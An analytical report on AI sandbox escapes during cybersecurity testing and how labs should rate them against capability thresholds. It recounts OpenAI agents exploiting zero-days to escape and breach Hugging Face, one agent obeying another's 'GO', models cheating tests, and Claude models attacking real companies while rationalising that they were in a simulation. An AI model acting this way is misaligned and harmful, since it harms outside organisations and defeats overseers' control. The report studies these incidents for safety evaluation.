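The agents took direction from each other, but no human was directing the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. This raises the separate question of whether something a group of agents achieved counts as a capability of one model.

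### "Many" systems and "all severity levels"

The rest of the first criterion is harder to meet. The exploits must be for zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". In OpenAI's accounts, agents found previously unknown flaws mainly in two places. Several were in the package service, a commercial product made by JFrog, and at least two were in the system Hugging Face uses to process datasets.

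Two products don't clearly count as "many". The 41 servers at Hugging Face add little to the count because they ran the same service, and a flaw that works on one copy is likely to work on the others. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services during the attack, but they used exposed credentials rather than new flaws.

The framework gives no number, though, and OpenAI doesn't appear to read the word very strictly. The examples it published when it rated Astra Critical came mainly from browser software and one operating system. The July agents also had no reason to attack a wide range of products, because they were looking for information about one test. The small number of systems they broke into is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't have broken into more.

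The word "critical" in "critical systems" is also open to dispute. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but it isn't a power grid or a hospital. OpenAI's framework explains why the Critical level matters by warning of attacks on "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". Agents took over OpenAI infrastructure in July, though only part of its research systems. The warning isn't part of the definition, but it suggests that OpenAI had events like this in mind.

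The requirement for "all severity levels" is the biggest obstacle to rating the July models Critical. Security teams grade a flaw's severity by how much damage an attacker could do with it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project (Fortune spelled the name Johnson) thought the models had reached Critical, but told Fortune that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for doubt. A model might also have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

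OpenAI's later technical report partly answers this. On 19 July, agents gained kernel-level control of one of OpenAI's machines, but they used a flaw that had recently become public and adapted an attack someone else had written. That took skill, but the flaw was not a zero-day. The incident also happened outside the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI does not clearly identify which model was responsible. The doubt Johnston raised in July therefore still stands.

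The phrase could also mean that the model must exploit flaws up to the most severe grade, but not necessarily one from every grade. The July agents would come closer to meeting the criterion on that reading, since flaws that let an outsider run commands on a company's servers are usually among the more serious. OpenAI has not said which reading it uses. On the public evidence, the internal model may well have met the first criterion, but nobody has shown that it did.

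### "Hardened" targets

Both criteria require hardened targets. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the wording of the threshold.

The sentence comes from a passage of advice to security teams, and OpenAI may not have been using "hardened" in the framework's sense. But it chose the word after a month of investigation, to describe the same event critics wanted it to rate. If OpenAI thinks the targets were not hardened enough for the Critical level, it needs to explain why it called them hardened in August.

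The details of the attack give some support to a stricter view. The package service still accepted some requests from users who had not logged in, even after OpenAI rebuilt it in early July. At Hugging Face, the agents started with valid user credentials. Their rapid progress from one server to several clusters could reflect either great skill or weak barriers inside the company's network. In a planned test, experts would normally settle this by inspecting the target's defences beforehand.

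How well the target is hardened is one of the main differences between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A model can reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, while Critical omits "reasonably". The framework defines neither "reasonably hardened" nor "hardened", so an operation like the one in July could count as High or Critical, depending on how good the defences were.

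OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, written as the company prepared for its first High-rated models in cybersecurity, also supports a lower rating. It described High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits to attack "well-defended systems" remotely. The July agents did roughly this at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the incident confirmed only a High rating. That argument is fairly strong against the claim that any zero-day attack makes a model Critical, but weaker against the second criterion, which concerns the attack as a whole.

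### "Novel" strategies and a "high level desired goal"

Under the second criterion, the model must devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets. The July agents carried out an attack from beginning to end, starting inside a sandbox and finishing with another company's private code and data. They had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, but the threshold concerns the attack, which succeeded.

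It is less clear whether the strategy was novel. The framework's explanation of the Critical level gives operations that use "novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations, and the July attack qualifies by that standard. OpenAI also called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. But the same report compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human groups and says that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The overall plan was fairly conventional, and most of its stages would be familiar to a security professional. The agents collected credentials, gained a foothold, increased their access and moved through the network.

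The model must also do this "given only a high level desired goal". The wording suggests a user who names an aim, such as getting into a certain company, and leaves the model to work out the rest. The July agents instead had narrow, detailed instructions to exploit one flaw in one program.

The agents seem to have met the condition, although a strict reader could object that they had a specific task rather than a broad goal. The task did not mention Hugging Face as a target or include a plan for attacking it. The agents had to decide that the company might hold something useful, and then work out how to get in. They had less guidance for the attack than the criterion allows, which makes the break-in stronger evidence of ability.

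The stronger objection is that many agents did receive detailed instructions, from other agents. Before the Hugging Face attack began, one agent became a major organiser of the work on cheating the test. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents they chose at random, nine had received work that originated with it. An agent that only followed instructions from the board had not devised a strategy. The agents that wrote those instructions and coordinated the attack were mostly running the internal model, so the objection is a much better defence of Sol's rating than of the internal model's.

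The evidence is stronger for the second criterion than for the first. The July attack fits OpenAI's own descriptions of the targets and of novel operations, and the agents did not need anyone to give them the goal. One could still reasonably reject the rating on the grounds that Hugging Face's defences were ordinary or that the strategy was familiar. Outside experts could check either claim if OpenAI published its reasoning.

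### The July dispute over the rating

The critics had much less information when they spoke to Fortune for an article published on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first announcement. Nathan Calvin, the Encode AI lawyer who thought the internal model appeared to be Critical, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going further. Despite the doubt about severity, Johnston pointed out that the system had worked by itself over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits.

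Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not cross the line into Critical, OpenAI had to say much more about "how this threshold works". This demand is easier to defend than a flat claim that the model was Critical, because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads "many" or "hardened". OpenAI could have met it by explaining its reasoning, even if it concluded that the model was not Critical.

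OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models met the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a thorough review, with outside advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee, followed by a technical report. OpenAI later promised, on 28 July, to review the incident under the Preparedness Framework. It had a fair reason to wait, because the investigation was still going on and a rating based on the first week's findings might have been too high or too low.

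Johnston also raised a complaint that did not depend on the Critical level. In February, safety experts had told Fortune that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work through a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Johnston argued in July that the model behind the break-in clearly had.

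The record supports Johnston on autonomy, since agents pursued the attack over several days with nobody guiding them. It is less clear that OpenAI broke its rule. The framework requires these safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and only a few staff used the research model. But OpenAI was also running large numbers of its agents in tests, and the framework does not specify whether testing on that scale counts as deployment.

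### What OpenAI has said about the ratings since

In its 7 August announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it had evaluated earlier models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", and assessed them as High rather than Critical. That rating is consistent with what Sol's agents did in July, when they mostly repeated attacks that others had developed. The statement doesn't settle Calvin's question about the internal model. The phrase "previous models" might include it, but OpenAI did not mention any assessment of that model.

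The technical report of 26 August gave no capability rating for either model. OpenAI wrote that its investigation and repairs had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and described the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. It did not report that either body had decided whether the internal model was Critical.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it called Astra the first model "we are designating" at that level. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level". The first phrase is true if OpenAI simply never rated the internal model. The second suggests that the internal model fell short of Critical, though it may only be a looser way of saying the same thing.

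No published rating of the internal research model is known as of early December 2026. OpenAI may have rated the model privately. In its framework, the company promises to publish results for "major deployments", and it could reasonably say that a research prototype was never deployed in that sense.

A Critical rating would have halted the model's development, but by 25 July OpenAI had already stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. The rating would have mattered more for later models of similar ability, because it would have shown how much hacking a model has to do outside a planned test before OpenAI calls it Critical.

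## Telling an escape from a fault in the test set-up

In July, OpenAI's agents got past barriers that the company had deliberately put up. Over the next three weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the testers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 disclosed more cases in which models had reached the internet from tests that the testers believed were offline. In these cases, the connection was open. A lab that rated such models as if they had broken out would credit them with a skill they had not shown. OpenAI made the opposite mistake in June and early July, when it treated a real break-out as an infrastructure problem and restarted the tests.

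### Five questions

Investigators can sort most cases by asking:

- Was there a working barrier? A barrier works if it would stop a model that uses its tools in the ordinary way. The testers' belief that they had sealed the sandbox isn't enough, so someone has to check what the network really allowed.
- Who or what removed it? The testers, a contractor or a software fault may have opened the way. The event is an escape only if the model got past the barrier itself.
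- How hard was the step the model took? Loading a web page takes almost no skill, while finding a zero-day takes a great deal.
- Did the model have reason to know it was out of bounds? The answer depends on its instructions and on what it saw along the way.
- Would a weaker model have done the same? If last year's model gets through the same gap, the event reveals little about what the new model has gained.

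The state of the barrier, and who removed it, determine whether the event was an escape. The difficulty of the step and the comparison with weaker models show how much the event reveals about the model's ability. What the model had reason to know is mainly evidence about its propensity. Investigators need all five answers because an escape can be easy, and a model that uses an open connection can still do something difficult after connecting.

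### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI labs, supplied the environment for all six runs. Each task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

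In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then entered more of that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Anthropic described the techniques as basic. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasted them with OpenAI's case, in which agents had needed a zero-day to get online.

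In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident that the search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems from another of Irregular's tests. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Meta's disclosure of 5 August concerned Muse Spark 1.1, which had been attempting a capture-the-flag test, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The testing company Meta blamed was again Irregular, The News reported in *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

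OpenAI also had a case in Irregular's environment, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI wrote that its model appeared to exploit a basic vulnerability in a real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these accidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. Anthropic gave the same explanation for the attacks by Opus 4.7. If both companies used the same challenge, two different models made the same mistake in it, which would suggest that the set-up explains more of what happened than either model's ability does.

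Irregular agrees with its clients that the fault lay in the test environment. It told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Irregular has an interest in making the attacks sound minor, but it is also attributing them to a fault in its own product. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests and promises a white paper on them.

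A harness fault therefore caused all of these containment failures, and none was an escape. In the letter, the senator questions Meta's sandboxing, anomaly detection and governance of tests with reduced safeguards. Those are fair questions about the company's care, whoever made the mistake, but the answers wouldn't show how well Muse Spark can hack.

The attacks happened so rarely and so late in the tests that ordinary monitoring could easily miss them, CTech reported. Anthropic's affected runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. This complicates the idea that any model would have used the open connection. But the useful figure is the share of affected runs among those where the connection was really open, which would be much higher than six in 141,006 if most of the 141,006 runs were properly sealed.

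### Who tested Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also got online during a hacking test, and reports differ on who ran the test. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an incident database entry with a summary marked as AI-generated, places the test in the UK. RANE's *China Moonshot AI Escapes Sandbox During Testing* (2026) names the tester as Frontier Security, a US-based research organisation, and links the UK only to the sandbox software.

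RANE's version is correct. Frontier published the finding itself, and its researchers explained it to Wired. They had used Inspect, an open-source toolkit that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers to anyone who wants to test a model, as Forkast reported. AISI also tested Kimi K3, but in a separate exercise with its American counterpart, CAISI, which they describe in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The mistake may have come from confusing the two tests.

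Kimi K3 found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It copied the benchmark's public files, which included the answers, and looked up the solution instead of working it out. It did not hack anyone, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains that Frontier had expected the evaluation to block outside access.

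Forkast also reports that people disagree about the cause because they disagree about how evaluation software should handle network isolation. Settling that would determine whether Frontier or the toolkit's developers should change something. It wouldn't change the classification, because in every account the way out was already open when Kimi K3 found it.

This was a fault in the test set-up, though several headlines called it an escape. Copying public files from GitHub is an everyday task for a programmer, and much weaker models can do it, so the event should barely change an estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability. It is evidence that the model will cheat on a test when it can, and it invalidates the model's score on the tasks concerned.

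### Barriers with common mistakes in them

Some sandboxes have a real barrier with a well-known kind of weakness. Many testers run a model's commands in a container, and a careless setting can leave a way out of it.

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which a model must break out of a container and retrieve a flag. The container sits inside another sandbox, so a model that escapes it remains contained. The scenarios range from simple misconfigurations to multi-step attacks on the operating system's kernel. AISI, which developed the benchmark, released only scenarios based on known kinds of weakness and kept a private set for its own tests. AISI's main finding is that advanced models can "reliably escape common misconfigurations when prompted to do so".

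A model that gets out this way in an ordinary test has escaped, since it had to get past something, and the testers have also made a mistake. But if current models can reliably do the same on request, the lab learns little about a new model's ability from the escape. It could still learn about the model's propensity to escape, because the benchmark asks models to break out and an ordinary test doesn't.

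After an unplanned escape, a lab could also use the benchmark to compare its model with weaker ones, by finding the scenario most similar to the gap the model used and checking which older models can solve it. If a model from a year earlier can, the escape is poor evidence that the new one has crossed a threshold.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

The July breach of OpenAI's sandbox is a clear case of an escape. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its software package service, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the service and failed, so the barrier was working at that point. Agents got through on 8 July by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

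This was also a different flaw from the one that agents had used in late June, which OpenAI had just blocked. Finding a second unknown flaw within two weeks is better evidence of skill than finding only one, which could be luck.

The agents had reason to know they were out of bounds, since their instructions limited them to one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

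The table applies the five questions to the main cases.

| Case | Working barrier? | Who opened the way? | Hardest step | Reason to know it was out of bounds? | Would a weaker model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Irregular's tests | No | The people who set up the test | Basic attacks on real companies | Mixed: the prompt described a simulation, but signs of the real internet built up | Probably; an early Opus 4.6 did something similar |
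| Kimi K3 | No, on the route it used | The set-up, though the exact cause is disputed | Copying public files | Some, since it looked up answers it was meant to work out | Almost certainly |
| Container with a common misconfiguration | Partly | The model, with help from the testers' mistake | Exploiting a known kind of weakness | Depends on the instructions | Often; the benchmark can check |
| OpenAI's agents in July | Yes | The agents | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Yes | Not established |

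### Broken tasks and real escapes

The July escape also involved a harness fault, in the tasks themselves. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

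Some of that difference may be due to how long the agents worked. They rarely gave up, so they spent longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the board. An agent with a task that was merely very hard might also have looked for a way out.

An unsolved task also isn't necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody could break into the target program using the flaw that the task specifies. ExploitGym's developers had not intended to include such tasks, but it can be difficult to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Wijk and colleagues cite the developers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible in this sense. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that went unsolved. Perhaps models captured some flags by forbidden routes and received credit for them, or perhaps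 the estimate is too high.

The broken tasks help explain why so many agents looked for a way out and where they looked. The tasks concerned flaws in existing software, so stuck agents often thought of downloading other versions, which led them to the package service. If OpenAI had removed every impossible task beforehand, fewer agents would probably have tried to get out, but the flaw they exploited and their ability to exploit it would have remained.

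An incident record should therefore allow for more than one cause. A lab that can record only "faulty tasks" will lose the evidence of the model's skill. If it can record only "escape", it may leave the tasks unrepaired, and the next model could try to get out for the same reason.

### The warning signs from May to July

OpenAI had seen agents get past its barriers before July. In a near miss on 8 May, an agent in training tried to get online through the package service and failed. Its spreadsheet task depended on online files it couldn't reach, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible.

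Over the next few days, other agents began leaving notes in the service, asking each other for files their tasks required. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a weakness in the service, partly with help from those notes. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board around that time, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

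The agents carried on for another week, until their activity overloaded the service and it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the service's maker, on 6 July, and cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July.

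OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and closed the hole that the agents had used. But it repaired only the package service and left the models and tasks unchanged, so in the next runs it again gave many tasks that no model had solved to an internal model that had helped take over the service. OpenAI says that the message board's existence, and the significance of agents communicating with each other, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", yet the responders on 27 June had already identified the board.

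By 6 July, a day before testing resumed, OpenAI had enough evidence to answer most of the five questions, and those answers describe an escape. Agents were not supposed to have administrator control, and they had removed the barrier that kept them from it. The step was hard enough to require a flaw that the maker didn't know about, which is why OpenAI was reporting the flaw. The test's instructions had ruled out such a step. Only the comparison with weaker models was missing.

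There are reasonable excuses for not stopping the run at the first alert. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, and stopping every run that did it would stop many harmless ones. OpenAI also notes that behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. These excuses are weaker for 5 July, when the evidence included a compromised service. OpenAI now accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

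The delay may also have affected the model itself. OpenAI trained the internal model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. It found that agents had learned in training to improvise such channels, and that the training had reinforced the habit. A containment failure during training can therefore change how a model behaves in later tests, even if the testers have fixed the gap by then.

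### What a configuration error leaves unexplained

A configuration error can explain how a model got online, but not what it did next. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, made this point about Kimi K3 when he told Wired that the sandbox did have a leak, but that the model also "took advantage of that loophole".

The objection is stronger against Anthropic's models, which broke into real companies. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 reasoned early that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

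Anthropic's view has moved towards the objection. On 30 July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In its later assessment, it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It had since restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way about where they were and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

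Tests by AISI provide a useful comparison because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, AISI gave the models internet access on purpose rather than by accident. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. If internet access alone explained such conduct, more of the seven models would probably have shown it. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, so the set-up may have contributed here too.

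The reply to the objection is that using a connection that already works takes no hacking ability, so it shows little about a model's skill. Anthropic's models then used basic techniques against weakly protected systems. Anthropic's planned tests already included benchmarks on finding new vulnerabilities, which is much harder. A lab that raised a model's capability rating because the model had guessed a weak password would be ignoring better evidence.

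The objection and the reply are both right, because the first concerns conduct and the second concerns ability. The reply goes too far only if a lab uses it to dismiss everything that happened after the model got online. Mythos 5 kept going through a long series of obstacles before it published its software, and two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Those steps are still evidence of what the models can do, even though the harness fault means that getting out is not.

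### Logs and reruns

To answer the five questions, investigators need records that many test environments don't keep by default:

- the network rules in force during the run, and a log of every connection that the sandbox allowed or refused;
- the exact instructions, including any statement about internet access or permitted targets;
- complete transcripts of the model's actions and written reasoning, with a time for each action, in storage that the model can't alter;
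- records of uneventful runs in the same environment, to show how often models had the same opportunity and left it alone;
- a list of tasks that no model has solved by the intended route.

OpenAI's records from July fell short of this. Its transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI could retrieve. Sandbox resets had erased small parts of many transcripts. OpenAI also didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much, but they couldn't rule it out.

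METR has proposed a longer list of questions for outside investigators, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The questions cover the conditions of the incident, the safeguards that were active, the agents' reasoning, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

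Records show what happened in one run. To find out why it happened, testers have to run the model again and change one thing at a time. They can repair the barrier and see whether the model still gets out, replace the impossible tasks and see whether it still tries, or state the limits of the task more plainly. OpenAI's preliminary experiments found that using the instructions and harness from Codex, its coding product, could reduce attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure in ExploitGym to less than 1% of their usual rate. The set-up can therefore greatly change a model's conduct without changing its underlying ability.

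Reruns can also correct a misleading first impression. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and the company at first presented this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the first outcome may have been luck.

Comparisons with weaker models need particular care because a model that doesn't exploit a fault may still be able to. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which were presumably no less able to do it. To learn whether a weaker model could have done the same, testers have to instruct it to try and give it proper tools. Anthropic is also cautious about these figures because the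 models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the reruns.

All of this requires access to the model. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't use the internal model it had locked away after the break-in. Locking it away was sensible, because the model had just attacked two companies' systems. But unless OpenAI restores a copy under tighter controls, nobody can test whether the model would have escaped from a better sandbox, or how much further it could get than a weaker model.

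## Whether one escape proves a capability

Once investigators have established that an event was an escape, the lab still has to decide whether a single success shows that the model has a dangerous capability. The argument for counting it has three premises:

1. A capability threshold describes something a model can do.
2. Whatever a model has done, it can do.
3. During the escape, the model did what the threshold describes.

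If all three are true, the model meets the threshold, even if nobody planned the test. The critics who told Fortune in July that OpenAI's internal model looked Critical were reasoning roughly this way. The argument's weak point is the word "can", which could mean that a model has some chance of doing a thing or that it does the thing dependably. The argument works only if "can" has the same meaning throughout.

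### What thresholds describe

The premise about thresholds is the safest of the three. OpenAI explains its thresholds in terms of what an AI system could do alone or help a person do, and its definitions of High and Critical hacking ability do not refer to any test.

A model can have an ability before anyone tests for it. A lab could object that a threshold means little without tests, and OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can build or adopt evaluations that measure the relevant abilities. But this rule requires only that suitable tests exist, not that anyone has already run them on the model.

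While working on OpenAI's benchmark of 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which its testers apparently hadn't asked it to do. OpenAI mentioned this when it explained why it had rated the model Critical. This happened inside a planned test, so it isn't a precedent for counting escapes, but it suggests that a result can matter even if nobody designed the test to produce it.

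### One success and general ability

Philosophers disagree about whether doing something proves the ability to do it. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) imagines a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by luck. Afterwards, it seems undeniable that the player was able to hit it on that throw. Before the throw, though, "I can hit the bullseye" would have been a boast, because it suggests that the player controls the result. Boylan concludes that past success shows past ability, but that success doesn't entail ability in general.

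Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the link between success and ability with the example of Susie, a child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If someone asks how likely Susie is to be able to hit it at three o'clock, the natural answer is 0.1%, the same as her chance of hitting it. If ability required control, the answer should be that she clearly can't. Mandelkern therefore thinks a lucky hit is enough for ability on that occasion. But he adds that everyone will agree one success doesn't establish a general ability, such as being able to hit bullseyes whenever one wants.

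A capability threshold concerns general ability, because a lab needs to know what a model could do in future, on other targets and perhaps for other people. The point that Mandelkern expects no one to dispute therefore counts against the argument that one escape proves a capability.

Harding and Sharadin apply this debate to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model has a capability roughly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. By this standard, an escape is evidence of a capability, but to establish the capability, someone would have to show that the model could escape again.

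*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, draws a similar line. It sorts problems into three groups by the model's probability of solving them: those it has practically no chance of solving, those it solves at or above a chosen rate called δ (delta), and those in between, where results vary widely. The paper uses δ to exclude "lucky guesses". One genuine success shows that a task isn't practically impossible for the model, but doesn't show that the model has reached δ.

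*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar tasks. It mainly warns about failures, since a model may fail one item because the wording is ambiguous or its answer is read incorrectly. But under the same definition, a single success is not enough to show a capability either.

These definitions suit people who want a model to be useful. A company that uses a model for its accounts needs it to succeed nearly every time, but a criminal who can easily retry may need only one success. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a success rate, so a lab can't simply apply the company's standard and dismiss a rare success. It is more defensible to assume that a model can do anything it has already done, at some rate and under some conditions. The lab then has to estimate that rate and decide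 whether it is high enough to be dangerous.

A complicated break-in is unlikely to succeed by luck. If an attack has five steps and a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each by luck, it will complete all five only once in 100,000 attempts on average. A long chain of successful steps is therefore better evidence of skill than one successful step, provided that investigators know how many attempts the model made.

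### Illustration: rare successes in small and large samples

Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack once in every 2,000 runs, on average, and that each run is independent of the others. A lab that tests the model 50 times has this chance of never seeing the attack succeed:

(1 − 1/2,000)^50 ≈ 0.975, or 97.5%

In 20,000 runs, the lab would expect about ten successes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. It would need about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

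A small test can also miss successes that are much more common. If a model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence limit. Incidents can therefore reveal abilities that planned tests miss, because labs run models many more times outside those tests. The July break-in did begin in a planned test, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in it.

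However, a rare success is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. If exactly one of 20,000 runs succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would range from about 1 in 790,000 to 1 in 3,600. An attacker might find the higher rate useful and the lower one nearly worthless.

The danger also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, an attacker can keep trying an attack that works once in 2,000 runs. But if each attempt also has a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of succeeding before that happens is only about 5%. A lab should therefore record how many attempts came before a success and whether anyone could have stopped them.

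The assumption of independent runs is clearly false for July, since hundreds of agents shared discoveries and reused each other's attacks. If one agent finds a flaw and 200 others copy its method, that is much closer to one discovery than to 201. To estimate the model's ability, investigators should count separate discoveries.

### Illustration: how far one event should move a rating

The remaining premise is that the model did what the threshold describes. In July this depended on disputed terms such as "hardened" and "novel", and an escape will rarely fit every word of a threshold that its authors wrote with other events in mind. A lab can avoid an all-or-nothing answer by asking how much likelier the event would be if the model were above the threshold than if it were below it. This number is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on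 new evidence:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Suppose staff initially think there is a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold, or odds of 3 to 7. The model then escapes by a route that is ten times as likely for a model above the threshold as for one below it. The odds rise to 30 to 7, a probability of about 81%. If the testers had left an easy way out, the escape might be only 1.25 times as likely for a model above the threshold. The odds would then be 3.75 to 7, a probability of about 35%.

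These figures are invented, and in practice staff might disagree about both the starting probability and the likelihood ratio. If staff had started at 5%, the same likelihood ratio of 10 would bring them only to about 34%. To get from 30% to 95%, they would need an event about 44 times more likely from a model above the threshold than from one below it. Few single incidents would justify that ratio unless the lab had good evidence that weaker models couldn't have done the same.

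The number of runs also affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose the threshold separates models that succeed at an attack once in 200 runs from models that succeed once in 2,000. In a test of 50 runs, the stronger model has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once and the weaker model about 2.5%, so at least one success is about nine times as likely from the stronger model. In 20,000 runs, both models are almost certain to succeed at least once. Knowing only that the attack succeeded would then barely help the lab tell them apart, and it would need to know whether there were about 100 successes or about ten.

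An escape from a large test can still be informative. If a weaker model would succeed only once in two million runs, it would have about a 1% chance of succeeding in 20,000. A single success in 20,000 runs would then strongly suggest a stronger model. This is one reason to compare a model with its predecessors after an escape. Without that comparison, it can be hard to tell whether the escape resulted from greater capability or from the number of attempts.

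### Events that nobody can rerun

One objection to counting an escape is that nobody fixed the number of attempts, the available help or the state of the target beforehand. Other people can also repeat a planned test to check whether the first result was a mistake, but in the July case OpenAI has restricted access to the main model.

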